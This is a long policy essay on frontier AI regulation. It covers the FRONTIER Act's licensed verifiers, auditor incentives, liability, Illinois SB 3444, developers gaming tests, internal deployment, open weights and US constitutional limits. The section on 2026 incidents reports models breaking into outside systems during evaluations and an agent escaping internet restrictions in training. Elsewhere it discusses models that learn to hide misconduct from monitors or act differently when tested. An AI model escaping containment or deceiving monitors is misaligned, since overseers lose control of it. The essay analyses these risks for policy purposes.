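The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives keeps the draft's pass mark, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under its definition, a model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

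The test compares total benefit with total risk, so a model can pass even if it lacks a cheap safeguard. In the earlier example, a court applying SB 1047's standard might have faulted Calder for leaving out a cheap filter. Under the FRONTIER Act, Heron passes without the filter because its benefits of $50 million a year exceed its expected harm of $1 million. A very useful model may also pass despite being more dangerous than a less useful one. The bill gives no method for valuing a scientific discovery or a death, so two verifiers who agree on every test result could still reach different verdicts.

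To get a licence, a verifier submits a plan that describes its tests, how it would recommend corrections, and how it would update its methods for new models. The Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the verifier is independent of the AI industry. The detailed standards would therefore come from private plans that the government has approved.

Supporters see this as the bill's main strength. In *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that fixed rules won't work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Fathom promotes independent verification. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says verifiers make the system adaptive "in a way static rules never could". Bullock criticised the draft but calls the new version by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere.

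### What follows a bad report

The verifier reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Its work covers internal use as well as release. Suppose Calder has grown into the top tier and its verifier recommends a better filter. Calder has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do in response, and the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, Calder must send the findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

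The bill does not clearly require Calder to build the filter. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing access, not responding, not publishing, or misrepresenting the facts, but none for a bad verdict. One clause requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The clause is in a list of rules for verifiers, so it probably concerns verifiers' mistakes, though an ambitious Under Secretary might try to use it against developers.

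The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and developers in the two upper tiers would have to follow their own frameworks. The July bill therefore contains a binding management rule, but its performance standard doesn't bind developers directly.

Only an emergency order could stop Heron. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the attack need not be close. Heron's estimated 1-in-100 chance per year might then qualify, although a court could give "imminent" its ordinary, narrower meaning.

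A temporary order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. Except for constitutional claims, courts cannot review a temporary order until there is a final one. They can set aside the final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Disobeying an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks ten years in prison.

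The Secretary can write an order that applies only when particular safeguards are missing. For example, an order could forbid Calder from selling Heron without the better filter. The government can therefore require corrections in an emergency. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of Heron and new models trained largely on its outputs, so Calder could not avoid the order by distilling Heron into a model with another name.

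According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of a further revision on 19 November, with the full text to follow. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, so the main gap remains. If a verifier concludes that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, the developer may still be able to release the model unless the danger is urgent.

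### Who pays the auditor

In the July bill, the developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays it, so a strict verifier may lose work to a lenient one, as with the evaluators in Anthropic's draft. The bill prohibits financial ties between developer and auditor, and payment that depends on the result, but only for the yearly compliance audit. It leaves the equivalent rules for licensed verifiers to the Under Secretary.

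How auditors are paid can affect what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

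Congress could copy this design by charging developers a fee and having the Under Secretary assign the verifiers. But the experiment depended on measuring the same smokestacks a second time, and AI regulators would find it harder to tell a dishonest verifier from one that used a different but reasonable test.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegated checking can go wrong even when the government keeps the final decision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own engineers. The MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed,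 killing 346 people in total.

The US House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (2020) describes how warnings failed to reach the regulator. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this finding with the FAA. Boeing also made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not know. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the engineers who did delegated work said they perceived undue pressure.

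The case is only a partial argument against delegation. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in 2020 that the certification system was sound overall, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under it. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve individual engineers and prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's engineers, because they would not be the developer's employees and would report directly to the government. But they could still miss a test result that nobody showed them. The June draft would have protected employees who reported violations, with reinstatement and double back pay for anyone dismissed. The July bill dropped this protection, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical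 Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits. If a model assessed by a licensed verifier causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that was merely careless would owe them nothing. This fits poorly with Freedman's hope for verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Supporters could reply that few companies would take the work if one mistake might bankrupt them.

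The Under Secretary would still have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified fail the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction, and been ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to find faults, but the incentive may be weak for rare catastrophes, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before anything exposed its mistakes. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Congress's watchdog would also report each year on the market for verifiers and their independence.

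### Liability in place of a ban

Liability, like disclosure, doesn't require a pass mark, so a safe model can't be kept off the market for failing a test. Calder also knows more about Heron than any regulator does, and because it may have to pay for harm, it has a financial reason to act on that knowledge.

This works only if Calder can pay. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company that cannot cover the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose Heron adds a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a $100 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million a year. If Calder has $2 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would cut society's expected loss by $50 million a year but Calder's by only $1 million. Calder would not buy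 the safeguard unless it had at least $20 billion to lose.

Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer might charge Calder less if it added the safeguard. But insurers also have limited funds, and they have little data on AI catastrophes. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and pay into a shared pool after an accident, which together provide roughly $16 billion. Congress still requires a licence for every plant, treating liability as an addition to approval.

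Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes a different remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When a small accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one, courts would add punitive damages to account for harm that victims could not have been compensated for. In Heron's case, $98 million of the expected yearly loss comes from harm beyond what Calder could pay for. If such a warning accident happens every ten years on average, damages of $980 million each time would cover ten years of that loss. If one happens only every hundred years, the damages would have to be $9.8 billion, which Calder could not pay.

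Victims who sue also have to win their case. If somebody used Heron to make a pathogen, Calder would argue that the attacker's crime caused the deaths, and the victims would need records showing that Heron made a real difference. A House Democrat has drafted legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, and the SAFE AI Act has its own liability rule. Such laws can help victims recover money, but the Institute for Security and Technology observes that liability does not undo a catastrophe.

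The same analysis points out that legislators must decide who can sue, what standard of care applies, and whether following safety rules excuses a developer from liability or only counts as evidence of care. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, is unusually generous to developers on the last point.

### Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444 is separate from SB 315, the disclosure law that Illinois enacted. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would exempt a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it met three conditions:

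- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly
- it published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- it published a transparency report when it released the model

The bill defines critical harm much as New York's 2025 text did, with the same minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The exemption covers only critical harm, so Calder could be liable for a negligent release that seriously injured 99 people but exempt if the same negligence seriously injured 100.

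The protocol must summarise the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them. For each threshold, the developer need only give an "illustrative summary" of actions it "may" take. Calder could write that it may add safeguards to a model that raises novices' success by more than ten points. It could then add a weak filter to Heron and keep its exemption even if Heron later helped somebody kill 1,000 people. The victims' families would have to prove recklessness rather than ordinary carelessness, which usually means showing that Calder knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

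The bill requires Calder to follow its protocol only before release. If its filter stopped working for eleven months after release without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's classifier did, Calder might keep the exemption.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Both could improve safety, but the developer would not need a good result from the federal evaluation. If the agency concluded that Heron was dangerous, Calder could still release it and claim the exemption, though the warning would help victims argue that Calder had been reckless.

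An exemption could reasonably reward developers that exceed what the law requires, but SB 3444 grants one for a protocol whose contents the developer largely controls. A better bill would require the protocol to meet an outside standard, or would treat compliance only as evidence that the developer took care.

### The case for standards set by government

The advocacy groups' September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), gives further reasons for government standards. Its signatories, twenty organisations and five individuals, argue that the summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts show that companies can't be left to write their own safety rules. They say companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor legislators can tell whether companies keep their commitments. The signatories range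 from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and include Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly.

The July FRONTIER Act would meet some of these demands by requiring audits and government approval of the verifiers' methods. But the letter asks for binding standards that the government itself sets. Under a law with such standards, Calder would have to correct Heron's filter whenever it missed one, even if the danger was not urgent.

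The strongest practical objection is that the government doesn't yet know how to measure much of what it would regulate. In a June piece on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that even tests for cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed methods, and that loss of control and AI systems' ability to improve themselves are even harder to measure. It also doubted that enough qualified auditors exist. If regulators develop tests with the companies and rely on the companies' measurements, industry could shape the standard even when the government formally writes it.

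This objection also applies to private verification. A verifier cannot measure loss of control any better than the government can, and it has to reach a verdict every six months. Licensing several verifiers may encourage them to try different methods, but developers could then choose whichever method gave the most favourable result. The Institute suggests that, with only about five leading developers, the government might do better to test the models itself, which would be faster to set up and would avoid auditors who depend on the companies they assess.

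Congress faced a similar lack of tests when it began regulating car safety. In September 1966 it gave officials less than five months to issue initial standards based on existing ones, and told them to issue revised standards a year later. An AI law could start with novice trials and attacks on safeguards, which different laboratories can repeat once a regulator has specified the method. It could require developers to report evidence about loss of control but set no pass mark until researchers had a test that predicted how models behave in use.

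## How developers could respond to a ban

Once a failed test can keep a model off the market, developers have a financial reason to avoid failing. Some will make the model safer, while others may avoid the test, weaken it, or find a use for the model that the law does not cover.

### The incentive to avoid bad news

Suppose a law forbids the release of models that fail a safety test but doesn't require developers to take the test. In an invented example, taking it is worth $50 million to a large developer, because the result would help engineers find faults and might reassure customers. The model has a 10% chance of failing, which would cost the developer $1 billion in lost sales. The expected loss is therefore $100 million, twice what the test is worth, so a developer that cares only about money will skip it.

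With these figures, a developer benefits from running the test only if the chance of failing is below 5%. Developers will therefore tend to test models they are already confident will pass and leave doubtful ones untested. A regulator might treat a missing result as a bad sign, but the company can reply that it didn't have time to run the test.

If a model can't be released without the test, skipping it costs the developer the full $1 billion, while taking it costs $50 million on average. But the developer still gains from anything that lowers its 10% chance of failing. If it can choose its own tester, and a lenient one would fail the model only 2% of the time, the expected loss from a fail drops from $100 million to $20 million. The developer could then pay the lenient tester up to $80 million extra without being worse off.

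If the regulator assigns the tester, the developer can't choose its own, but it can still prepare the model in ways that improve its result without making it safer. Penalties deter this only if the expected fine exceeds what the developer saves by cheating. If cheating saves $80 million and the government catches one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed $800 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be too small even if the state caught every cheat.

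### Training to the test

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them. Suppose a model learns to refuse all 500 questions in a published bank. It may still answer the same questions when they are reworded, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would refuse real attackers.

The usual way to keep developers from training a model to the test is to keep the questions secret and replace them often. A regulator can also compare the model's results on old and new questions of equal difficulty. If it refuses to answer 99% of the old questions but only 82% of the new ones, the developer has probably trained it to the test, and the law can treat the lower figure as the model's score.

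Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected when they were being tested, show how far a company may go to pass a test. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. Texas Public Radio (2017) puts the worldwide total at about 11 million. Volkswagen paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and prosecutors indicted six executives and employees. A separate settlement with customers and the government cost up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars. The penalties and settlement together cost up to about $32,000 for each car sold in the United States.

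These large penalties came only after about six years of deception. Good Morning America reports that Volkswagen sold the cars from 2009 to 2015. The company also pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, which is a good reason to make developers keep full test records and to protect employees who report fraud.

An AI law could likewise forbid developers to build or train a model to behave differently in tests. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, while a model might learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it. If a developer penalises a model whenever monitors detect misconduct, the model may learn to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged a version of this risk in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), saying the company had designed its training to reduce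 the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. A rule that punishes only deliberate cheating would miss behaviour that a model learned unintentionally. The law should also let a pass lapse when a model behaves much worse in use than it did in the test, whatever its developer intended.

### Choosing a weak test

Without falsifying anything, a developer can get a better result by testing less thoroughly. It might give testers two days to attack the model instead of two months, or hire people who have never broken a safeguard. The law can set minimum standards for the testers' time, skill, tools and access, and let the regulator assign them.

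Repeating a test and reporting only the best result is harder to spot. Suppose Heron's true gain is 14 percentage points, the limit is ten, and each trial has a margin of error of six points either way. One trial has about a 10% chance of showing a gain below ten. If Calder runs five independent trials, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a gain below ten. Calder could then submit only that trial.

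To prevent developers from reporting only their best results, the law can require them to register each trial before it starts and submit every result. Averaging Heron's five trials would cut its chance of passing to about 0.2%. The same rule should apply when a developer retests a failed model without changing it, since enough retests will otherwise eventually produce a pass by chance.

### Releasing a slightly changed model

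If a law bans only the model that failed, the developer could retrain it for a day and release it under a new name. The law can prevent this by extending the ban to any model derived from the failed one until the new version passes its own test. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work roughly this way, since they would cover modified versions by default.

A model that has passed can also become dangerous through small updates. Suppose Heron's gain was four points when it passed, and ten monthly updates each add 0.8 points. Each update looks minor, but together they raise the gain to 12 points, above the limit. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that current rules leave developers to decide which changes matter. California and New York let a company define in its own framework when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The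 EU's code requires a fresh assessment when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety justification no longer holds.

A better rule would compare each version with the last version that outsiders tested, rather than with the previous month's version. It could also require a new test once a year, or whenever the model gets powerful new tools.

### Moving release abroad

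A company whose model fails a safety test could block users at home and sell the model abroad, or transfer the weights to a foreign subsidiary and release the model from there. A law can cover foreign sales by applying to every model developed in the country, wherever the customers live. It can cover transfers by treating the movement of a failed model's weights abroad as a release, and export controls could support that rule.

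If a whole company moves abroad, the law can still bar it from serving customers in the country, as the EU does by restricting access to its market. Most American developers would be badly hurt by losing their home customers. Such a law would not cover foreign rivals that stay out of the country altogether. No American ban has been in force long enough to show how many companies would move.

### Keeping the model inside the company

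A model that fails a safety test can still be valuable to its developer. Calder can't sell Heron, but its engineers can use it to write code, analyse experiments and help build its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies may increasingly limit outside release anyway to gain an advantage over competitors. A ban on release would add to their incentive to keep models in-house.

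Internal use reduces some risks but may increase others. Calder knows its employees, and far fewer people can use the model, so a stranger is much less likely to get Heron's help with a pathogen. But Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Companies may also let a model change code, start training runs or direct other models. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could act against its developer's wishes with access that no customer would get.

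Outsiders are also less likely to notice a problem. Customers, researchers and journalists can find faults in a public product, while regulators usually learn about an internal product only from its developer. Kwon and Casper show that existing rules and bills only partly fill this gap.

| Rule or bill | What it requires for internal use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A framework that covers internal risks, and regular confidential summaries | What counts as using a model "extensively", and whether the summaries are accurate |
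| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same, plus registration of developers | Which models the registered companies use internally |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Code, data and weights, if the Energy Department asks | How the department learns which companies to ask |
| EU AI Act and code | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, if the Act covers the model | Full details of models that never reach the market |

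Kwon and Casper conclude that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no enforcement mechanism for systems that stay inside a company. That seems too strong, since the bill's daily fine also covers developers who refuse to take part. Their point about detection is more persuasive. A company that releases nothing may never come to the department's attention unless an employee reports it.

On one reading, the EU AI Act probably covers a model once its developer builds it into a system for internal use. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but using a model to speed up commercial AI development should not qualify. No court has tested this reading. Companies may also interpret their duties narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, covers models the company has deployed externally but only "in some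 cases" those it uses internally.

### The incidents of 2026

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during testing or internal use. In July, OpenAI models broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the break-ins happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called the incident the most severe the company had seen (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

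The Claude models that broke into outside systems were also undergoing cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

In the third case, OpenAI had given some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and during ordinary work it failed in new ways that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

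A ban on release would not have applied in any of these cases, because the developers were testing or using the models themselves. The first two also show that testing can do harm. If a law requires more tests with safeguards off, it needs rules for containing the models during the tests.

### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI has twice stopped work on its models though no law required it. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer while the company gathered evidence from smaller runs.

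On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run. The company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, with no internet access during frontier training.

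The pause shows that a developer can act within days, probably faster than a regulator could. But OpenAI decided for itself when the danger was over. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. This is a reason to have someone outside the company check such decisions, though it does not prove that the restart was unsafe.

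The incident disproved an assumption in OpenAI's safety case, that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A law based on that idea would apply much earlier than a ban on release. It would also need a reviewer to test the assumptions, since a well-argued document can still rest on a false one.

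### Extending a ban to internal use

Officials can enforce a ban on internal use only if they know which models exist. The law could require developers to report each model when its training passes a compute threshold, even if they do not plan to release it.

The law then has to define how much internal use is too much. It might, for example, treat use as extensive once more than 100 employees have access, or once the model can start training runs or change important code without a person's approval. Any numerical limit is somewhat arbitrary, but Calder could at least tell whether it had exceeded it.

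Finally, someone has to check whether developers comply. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. The SAFE AI Act would similarly place evaluators inside AI companies before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a voluntary version that the company began in November with four outside organisations. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. A statute could guarantee evaluators' access instead of leaving it to the company.

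The main objection is that a ban on internal use could stop the research needed to make a model safe. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the same activity can be both everyday work and part of development, so a strict rule might burden legitimate research. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports the objection, because limited internal use revealed faults that the tests had missed. A sensible law would let a small, closely monitored group keep working with a failed model, but forbid extensive use until the developer had fixed it.

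### Open-weight models

A false pass is more dangerous if the developer publishes the model's weights. Suppose a flaw adds a 1% chance of catastrophe per year. If Calder sells the model as a service and withdraws it after six months, the added risk is about 0.5%. If Calder has published the weights, copies stay in use, and the risk over ten years is nearly 10%, unless better defences reduce it.

Before a model is published, testers have to anticipate what users will do with it later. Users can remove its refusals with a little extra training, or connect it to tools that don't exist yet. Testers should at least try modifying the model themselves, perhaps with a fixed budget for retraining, and judge the most dangerous version they can produce.

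Such a rule could gradually end the publication of frontier model weights. If every new frontier model raises novices' success by more than ten points, companies can still sell access behind a good filter, but they can't lawfully publish the weights. Developers could try to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the capability never develops. This would be difficult if the same knowledge is useful in medicine, and users might be able to teach the model that knowledge afterwards.

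Supporters of open weights would see this as a serious loss. Anyone can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission, hospitals and small companies can run it without sending their data elsewhere, and no supplier can withdraw it or change it overnight. A strict ban would leave a few large companies in control of the most capable models.

Supporters of a ban can reply that researchers could study a dangerous model under supervision, while the victims of an attack would have had no say in whether the model was published. This argument is strongest when testers have demonstrated a dangerous capability and no comparable model is already public. It is much weaker when the only evidence is that a model is large or new, because the ban's drawbacks would then be definite and its benefit uncertain.

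Delaying the release of a model's weights may be a workable compromise for some risks. OpenAI's paper on cyber defence describes a brief period in which AI can help defenders fix weaknesses before attackers widely gain the same abilities. A law could hold back the weights for a year while defenders used the hosted version to find and repair flaws in important software. The delay would help less with biological weapons, because a software company can send out a repair in days, while a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

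## Constitutional limits and political misuse

If an American law stopped Calder from publishing Heron's weights, Calder would probably sue. It could argue that the ban violated its freedom of speech, that the procedure was unfair, or that the agency had gone further than Congress allowed.

### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment argument against a deployment ban has four steps:

1. A model's weights, or the text it produces, are speech.
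2. A law that forbids release until an official approves is a prior restraint, meaning that it stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.
3. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and allow licensing of speech only with strict safeguards.
4. A deployment ban has neither a strong enough justification nor those safeguards, so it is unconstitutional.

The first step relies largely on *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing his encryption program online. A federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was expression, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. It struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The panel stressed that much software is not expressive, and it left open the status of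 object code, the version a machine runs. *Bernstein* is not binding, because the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a decision.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They think it also probably protects text that people create with a model, as those people's own speech. The Supreme Court had not ruled on either question when they wrote.

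The third step is stricter for some kinds of restraint than for others. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it lost because it could not show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Heron's estimated 1-in-100 chance per year of enabling an attack would not meet that standard. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

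Licensing systems face a different test, from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, although the state admitted that it would have approved the film. The Court held that a censor must, within a short fixed time, either grant a licence or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, and that the court must decide quickly.

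A typical approval regime for AI would fail this test because it makes the developer prove that the model is safe. In the earlier example with a six-point margin of error, Heron's measured gain of 14 points would be too high for approval under such a regime, but not high enough for the government to meet its burden under *Freedman*. Mark and Scher expect a well-designed approval regime to survive a challenge, but they also want developers to make a safety case before release, which is hard to reconcile with a burden of proof on the government.

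### Whether a safety test is censorship

Defenders of a ban reply that the law regulates what a product does, regardless of the ideas it expresses. If a court agrees, it will treat the rule as content-neutral. The government then has to show only that the rule serves an important interest and is reasonably well fitted to it, and the full *Freedman* procedure does not apply. Courts have upheld several restrictions on software on this reasoning. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that the code expressed ideas, but found that the order was aimed at what the program did.

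The reply is weaker when testers grade a model's answers by their content. Mark and Scher concede that tests for biological risk will probably count as content-based. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, a standard that few laws meet. A ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, met it in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court did not require proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think the spread of biological weapons would fit this precedent, but some judges might find loss of control too abstract.

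The strength of the reply therefore depends on the kind of danger. If a model breaks into a power company's network, the harm occurs whether or not anybody reads its output. Heron's advice on pathogens is harmful only if somebody reads it and follows it, which is how speech usually causes harm. A ban based on hacking tests is thus easier to defend as a rule about conduct than one based on the novice trial. For biological risk, legislators would do better to forbid selling Heron without its filter than to ban its sale entirely, since a narrower rule is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. A test like China's, which counts answers that offend official political values, would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

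### Published weights and hosted services

If Calder wants to publish Heron's weights, its claim depends on whether the weights themselves are speech. Giving a file to anyone who wants it looks like ordinary publishing, and researchers learn from studying weights. But nobody can read a trillion numbers as an explanation, so weights resemble object code more than Bernstein's source code. The government also has a better reason to act in advance, because it cannot recall copies once the weights are published.

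If Calder sells access instead, the weights never leave its computers, and the argument is about whether Heron's answers are speech. That is easier to argue for the answers than for the weights, since customers read the answers and use them in their own writing. However, the government can restrict a service more narrowly, by requiring a filter that blocks only a few kinds of answer. The drawback is that a rule about which questions Heron must refuse is openly about content. Calder's speech claim would be weakest for a version of Heron that mostly carries out tasks on other computers.

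### Fair procedure and clear standards

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property or liberty without due process of law. Courts weigh the company's loss, the risk of a mistake, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's need to act. A company that has never had permission to release a model has less to lose than one whose product is already on sale, so due process matters more for blocking orders than for approval regimes. Mark and Scher think due process poses little danger to an approval regime, but they advise legislators to state when a developer becomes entitled to release a model.

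In an emergency, the government may act before holding a hearing, as long as the hearing follows soon. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately stop work at a dangerous surface mine, partly because the owner could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Heron could be off the market for 40 days before Calder got an answer. That is much slower than the mining law, though it might still be lawful. The export controls on Fable 5 gave the company even less protection. Bullock says the government improvised them from powers never designed for AI, "with no due process for the affected company".

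Due process also requires a law to be clear about what it forbids. Courts tolerate broad phrases such as "unreasonable risk" in business regulation, partly because companies can ask the agency for guidance, but they are stricter when a rule affects speech or carries a prison sentence. A law can reduce this problem by punishing only those who disobey a specific order. If Calder has received a written order to switch off Heron, it can't plausibly claim it did not know what the law required.

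### How far Congress can leave the pass mark to an agency

Congress may let an agency choose the number instead of writing the ten-point limit itself, provided the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In 2001 the Supreme Court accepted a very general principle, which required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-pollution limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health".

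A statute should say explicitly that an agency may forbid the release of a model, including the publication of its weights. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political significance, and ruled that the EPA had no such authority to make power companies shift away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that this doctrine applies to licensing frontier models, and find no existing agency with the necessary authority. They also doubt that a president could use the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence, to keep a product off the market.

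For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If Calder argued that Heron was not a "frontier model", a judge would not have to defer to the agency's definition. But if Congress had clearly left the choice of limit to the agency, and Calder argued for 15 points instead of ten, the judge would ask only whether the agency had considered the evidence and explained its choice.

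Gaps in a bill can be hard for an agency to fix later. The June draft of the Great American AI Act had no clear penalty for developers with inadequate safeguards, and Bullock doubted that courts would let CAISI create one under its general power to write rules. The same doubt applies to the FRONTIER Act's unclear clause on "corrective action".

Setting the pass mark by regulation also takes time. According to Mark and Scher, a significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, usually 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more days in a second review. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments. Congress can exempt an agency from some of these steps, and agencies can skip public comment for good cause, though courts interpret that exception narrowly.

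### Preemption

Congress can override even a constitutional state ban, and the June draft would have done so for three years. It covered any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, and defined development to include deciding, before deployment, whether a model meets the safety thresholds for release. A state ban tied to a failed safety test regulates that decision. The draft exempted laws that apply to businesses generally and laws on "post-deployment activities", so a state might still have been able to order a company to withdraw a model already on sale.

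Some commentators thought the draft would replace only disclosure laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thinks a court would probably read it more broadly. He reports that child-safety advocates and most of the AI safety community opposed the draft, and that many of them would have accepted a trade that replaced only those disclosure laws.

Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three major proposals of late 2026 would override stronger state laws. The hostile reactions to the June draft, and later to the state-law wording in Anthropic's draft, probably explain much of the change.

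| Federal choice | Effect on a state ban tied to a failed test |
|---|---|
| Override all state laws on AI development, as in the June draft | Suspended for three years |
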